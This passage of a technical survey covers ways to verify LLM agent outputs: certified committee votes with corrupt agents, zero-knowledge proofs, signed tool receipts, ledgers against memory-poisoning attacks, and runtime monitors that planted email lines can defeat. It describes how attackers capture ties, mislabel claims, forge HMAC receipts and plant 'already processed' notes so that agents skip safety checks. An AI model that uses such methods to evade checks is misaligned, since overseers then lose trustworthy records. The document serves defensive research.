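| 10⁻⁶ | 0.6% | almost 0% | under 0.001° |
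| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 16% | 0.06° |
| 10⁻² | 99.95% | 98% | 6.5° |

These are calculations for two machines, and a certificate needs at least five matching results. The preprint has a similar table, but it assumes 768 numbers per vector and uses the larger difference only in the last row. Elsewhere, the preprint wrongly suggests that rounding absorbs any difference smaller than the step.

A step of 10⁻² makes mismatches rare, but it can move the summary vector by 6.5 degrees, more than a sixth of the protocol's 37-degree limit. Hashing only the decision on each text (within the limit or not) would make mismatches even rarer. Two agents could still disagree about a text almost exactly at the limit, and an attacker could try to write such a text.

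Word-set overlap avoids the problem because a committee can calculate it in whole numbers from texts in a fixed format. The agents still have to agree on details such as the character encoding and how to convert letters to lower case, but once they do, honest agents always get the same result.

Xu and Ounis point out that this advantage would remain even if an attacker learned to evade the check. But a certificate for a check that no longer catches anything would be of little use to an auditor.

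The committee could also sign a digest of the submitted texts, which are already exact bytes. Anyone who later received the texts could run any detector they chose. The signed digest would prove what the agents wrote, but not which check the committee applied or what result it gave.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate for a deterministic check proves that a particular rule gave a particular result on a particular input, but not that the justification is sound. For instance, a word-overlap check ignores word order, so "rainfall follows deforestation" and "deforestation follows rainfall" could get equally valid certificates.

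*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis et al., 2026) surveys 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking. It defines a "warrant" as a record, separate from the verdict, that states what a system guarantees and on what grounds, and that others can check. It finds that automated fact-checkers routinely write justifications but lack a stated criterion for when one is correct, and it proposes that the evidence must entail the justification. A certificate based on word overlap can warrant only the weaker claim that the agents used similar words, because word overlap doesn't test entailment.

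One of Xu and Ounis's rounds ended with a valid certificate for the wrong verdict. Five honest agents voted "insufficient evidence", while three honest agents and the two corrupt agents voted "support". The protocol breaks ties in a fixed order that puts "support" first, and the five "support" texts were close enough to form a core. The committee therefore certified a verdict that most of its honest members had rejected and that did not match the dataset's label.

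The agents had applied the rules exactly as written. The attackers probably caused the tie by accident, because this was a static round, in which they could not see the honest votes, although Xu and Ounis say that they engineered it. In a rushing round, attackers who knew the tie-break order could cause a tie on purpose. Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevents this. It lowers the share of static rounds that end in a certified result from 90% to 88%, and leaves the share of rushing rounds at 92%.

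Certified text agreement did not make verdicts more reliable in that experiment either. In the static rounds, the verdict differed from the dataset's label for 10 of the 37 certificates that covered the texts and 1 of the 8 that covered only the vote. This doesn't show that text agreement makes verdicts worse, because the two types of certificate came from different rounds and only eight covered just the vote.

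### Why text agreement certifies no extra verdicts

Xu and Ounis prove that a committee can't use text comparison to certify verdicts that the vote count leaves in doubt, if both methods have to guarantee that the certified verdict is the most common one among the honest agents.

Votes alone give this guarantee when the leading verdict is ahead by more than *f* votes, because corrupt agents can add at most *f* votes to the lead. For example, with two corrupt agents and a lead of three, the honest agents must favour the leading verdict by at least one vote.

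To get the guarantee from text agreement, Xu and Ounis require a core larger than (*n* + *f*)/2. With *n* = 10 and *f* = 2, the core needs at least seven agents. They all have the same verdict, so at most three agents can oppose it, and the lead is at least 7 − 3 = 4. Any round that passes the text test has therefore already passed the vote test. For a core *C*, the general version of this containment lemma is

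$$\text{lead} \ge |C| - (n - |C|) = 2|C| - n > (n+f) - n = f$$

A verdict can pass certified voting and still fail the text test. For example, seven agents could vote "refute" but give such different reasons that only five of their texts form a core.

A protocol that accepts a verdict when either test passes therefore certifies the same rounds as voting alone. In the experiment, both methods certified the same 36 of 50 static rounds and the same 32 of 50 rushing rounds. The text test alone passed in only 17 static rounds and 14 rushing rounds. The match confirms that the software follows the proof, which does not depend on the data.

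The proof depends only on the number of members in the core, so it holds whether the text check uses word overlap, sentence encoders or even a perfect detector of corrupted justifications. A better text check can give an auditor more information about the reasons, but it can't increase the number of verdicts certified with this guarantee.

The lemma doesn't cover weaker guarantees. At the protocol's default settings, the two methods gave different results on one of the 50 static tasks, which was the tie that the corrupt agents captured.

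### Making a neural detector verifiable

Neural networks can also give identical results on every machine if they use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole-number multiple of a small unit. For example, with a unit of 0.001, the program stores 0.25 as 250. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, so if all agents use the same model file and the same rule for rounding after multiplications, they get the same output.

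The conversion changes the network slightly, so someone has to measure its detection rate again. Each agent also has to store and run the model, which is a 442 MB file for Xu and Ounis's encoder. But their determinism argument applies only to ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it doesn't show that a committee has to give up neural detectors.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. One agent could run the detector and publish the score with a proof. The other agents would then check the proof and sign the score instead of rerunning the detector.

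*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a whole agent run. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on those before it, so a single pass through the model can recompute every step once the transcript is complete. The system proves this pass, whereas earlier methods needed a separate proof for each token. It also links each tool result to a proof that the result came from a genuine execution.

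Proving a 512-token transcript from GPT-2 took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total. Proving was 767 times faster than with zkGPT, an earlier system. Checking the proof took 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361 seconds for zkGPT. For one run of a coding assistant, proving took 99.74 seconds and checking took 0.28 seconds.

GPT-2 is far smaller than the models that run today's agents, but a detector can be small too. At four bytes per parameter, the 442 MB encoder has about 110 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest GPT-2. Proving one of its scores might also take a few minutes, though this is a guess based on size alone. That wait would be acceptable for an audit record but not in a live conversation. Proving a grade from a commercial LLM judge would be much harder, because the model is larger and only the company that holds its weights could create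 the proof.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) argues that such proofs are too slow for interactive assistants and address the wrong problem. The speed objection predates the May 2026 revision of zkAgent, but a proving time of 100 seconds or more is still too long for most conversations. Faster proofs would not resolve the other objection, because a model can run correctly and still output a false statement, and the proof of that computation will be valid.

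The same is true of a detector. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that an NLI classifier gave "Shipping caused the loss" a low contradiction score, but the sentence would still be unsupported. Basu's objection applies equally to certificates for word overlap.

### Signed tool receipts

Basu instead records what an agent's tools returned and compares the agent's statements with that record. The software that runs the agent makes each tool call and creates a receipt with the tool's name, digests of its input and output, the number of results, selected facts and the time. It signs the receipt with HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key. The language model never has the key, so it can't create a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

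If an agent says that Alice sent five emails but the receipt records three, a program can flag the error. The agent also has to label each statement, for example as a direct tool result, an inference or a report from an outside source, and name the receipt behind it. The program applies a different check to each kind of statement.

Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, of which 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error. The checks took less than 15 milliseconds per response.

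| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False statement that a tool found nothing | 91.3% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |

When the system can't observe an agent's tool calls, it downloads the cited web pages again. This caught 78.4% of invented web addresses and added 200 to 500 milliseconds.

The program relies on the model to label its claims honestly. A corrupt agent could label a scope shift as an inference, and the program would then only check that the facts behind the inference exist. For example, "There was less ice all year round" would pass because the satellite data have a real receipt, even though they only cover the end of summer.

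The signature also covers less than Basu says. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula includes only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two digests and the time. Someone could therefore change the number of results or the selected facts without invalidating the signature. An auditor who had the original output could detect the change by comparing it with the receipt.

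HMAC is also a poor choice for convincing outsiders, because checking an HMAC signature requires the same secret key that creates it. An auditor who could check receipts could therefore also forge them. Public-key signatures solve this because anyone can check them, but only the owner of the private key can create them. The company could still sign false receipts with its own private key, so the strongest version would have the tool's provider sign each output.

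### Ledgers of completed steps

An agent may also justify skipping a safety check by saying that the check has already been done. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studies attackers who plant such statements in an agent's stored notes. For example, an agent that reads the planted note "Source X01 has been processed previously" treats it as its own memory and skips the check.

Their defence, PoEM, ignores the wording of the notes and keeps a separate ledger of safety steps that the agent's software has actually run. For each entry, the software computes a code from the action $a_i$, its subject $x_i$, the step number $s_i$ and the previous entry's code $m_{i-1}$:

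$$m_i = \text{HMAC}_k(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, m_{i-1})$$

Here, $\|$ joins the items and $k$ is a secret key. Because each code depends on the one before it, changing an old entry breaks the chain. The agent may skip a step only if the chain is intact and contains an entry for that step and subject.

Rahman and Kim compared PoEM with SENTINEL, a filter that looks for suspicious wording in the notes. The table shows how many of 300 attacks with reworded notes succeeded on each model.

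| Model | No defence | SENTINEL | PoEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 295 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 294 | 297 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 133 | 133 | 0 |

SENTINEL blocked every attack that used the original, more obvious notes, but rewording the notes made it ineffective. It also blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations, while PoEM blocked none and added only microseconds of delay.

PoEM's zeros largely follow from its design, since the software runs the safety step whenever the ledger has no matching entry. They apply only to decisions that a developer has connected to the ledger. The listed fields also omit a step's outcome, so a validation that ran and failed could count as completed unless the software records only successes.

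### Evidence attestations

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, use a ledger to control which conclusions an agent may report. Before any checking starts, their system fixes the combinations of evidence that would justify each conclusion. For example, a company might accept a software vulnerability report for investigation if it has a description and one of the following:

- a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed
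- a reference to a published advisory, with its web address

The system stores a hash of these requirements, so nobody can relax them unnoticed after a check fails. A program separate from the agent records the results and rejects any conclusion not supported by a complete combination of checks. It then writes the answer from a fixed template that lists the conclusion and its supporting checks, so the answer contains no free text that could be corrupted.

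Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records about software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent that could read the requirements but didn't have to follow them reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks, compared with none with PRIME.

Refusing unjustified conclusions can also make an agent settle for weaker ones. With refusals alone, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 30.1 points out of 100 for justified conclusions. Telling it which checks could still support a stronger conclusion raised the average to 45.5. When the program ran the remaining checks itself, the average reached 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks.

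The design rules out unjustified conclusions for any model, but "justified" here means only that the ledger satisfies the requirements. Khosravi and Huo write, "Authorization is not truth." The requirements might be wrong, or the ledger might contain a false result.

The second risk is greater when a check requires judgement. PRIME can accept an *attestation*, in which a named model or person records a judgement as evidence. If a model wrongly attests that passage 1 supports "less ice all year round", the program will treat the support as established. An auditor can at least find the judgement and see who made it, which is harder when the error is in a paragraph of prose.

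All three systems also assume that the attacker doesn't control the software that keeps the record. This is reasonable when the attacker can only plant text in an agent's notes or search results, but less reasonable in a committee where the attacker runs two of the agents on its own computers. It could then write anything in those agents' ledgers and sign them with the agents' keys. The other members would need evidence from outside those computers, such as tool outputs signed by the provider.

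### When attackers write the input

A deterministic rule can also fail because an attacker controls some of the data it reads. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this on recorded runs of LLM agents. They used a program called MonPoly to check the recorded actions against safety rules they had written in a formal language. One rule requires an agent to get approval before it deletes anything.

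The checks were repeatable. MonPoly and two other programs flagged the same 347 of the 483 multistep attacks in the STAC collection. On AgentDojo, which also includes harmless runs, the five general rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained few of the approvals the rules look for, so the rules mostly flagged any risky type of action, such as a payment.

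The checks were repeatable, but their rules still contained mistakes. The program that prepared the recordings treated the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it also matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Before the researchers corrected this and a similar error, the detection rate on AgentDojo was 61.6%, and 31.7% of harmless runs were flagged. If a committee had certified those results, its signatures would have been valid even though the results contained errors.

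The researchers also tested provenance rules, which check where a piece of data came from. For example, a rule might allow a payment only if the recipient's account number appeared earlier in the record. An attacker who can email the agent can put the number there. In the study, one planted line defeated a naive provenance check on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

A stricter version tied each value to the lookup that had produced it. In the payment example, the account number would have to come from a search of the company's supplier list, and finding it in an email would no longer be enough. This stopped the planted-line attack completely, without reducing detection or flagging more harmless runs. However, the stricter version still relies on the lookup, so an attacker who could add an account to the supplier list would pass it too.
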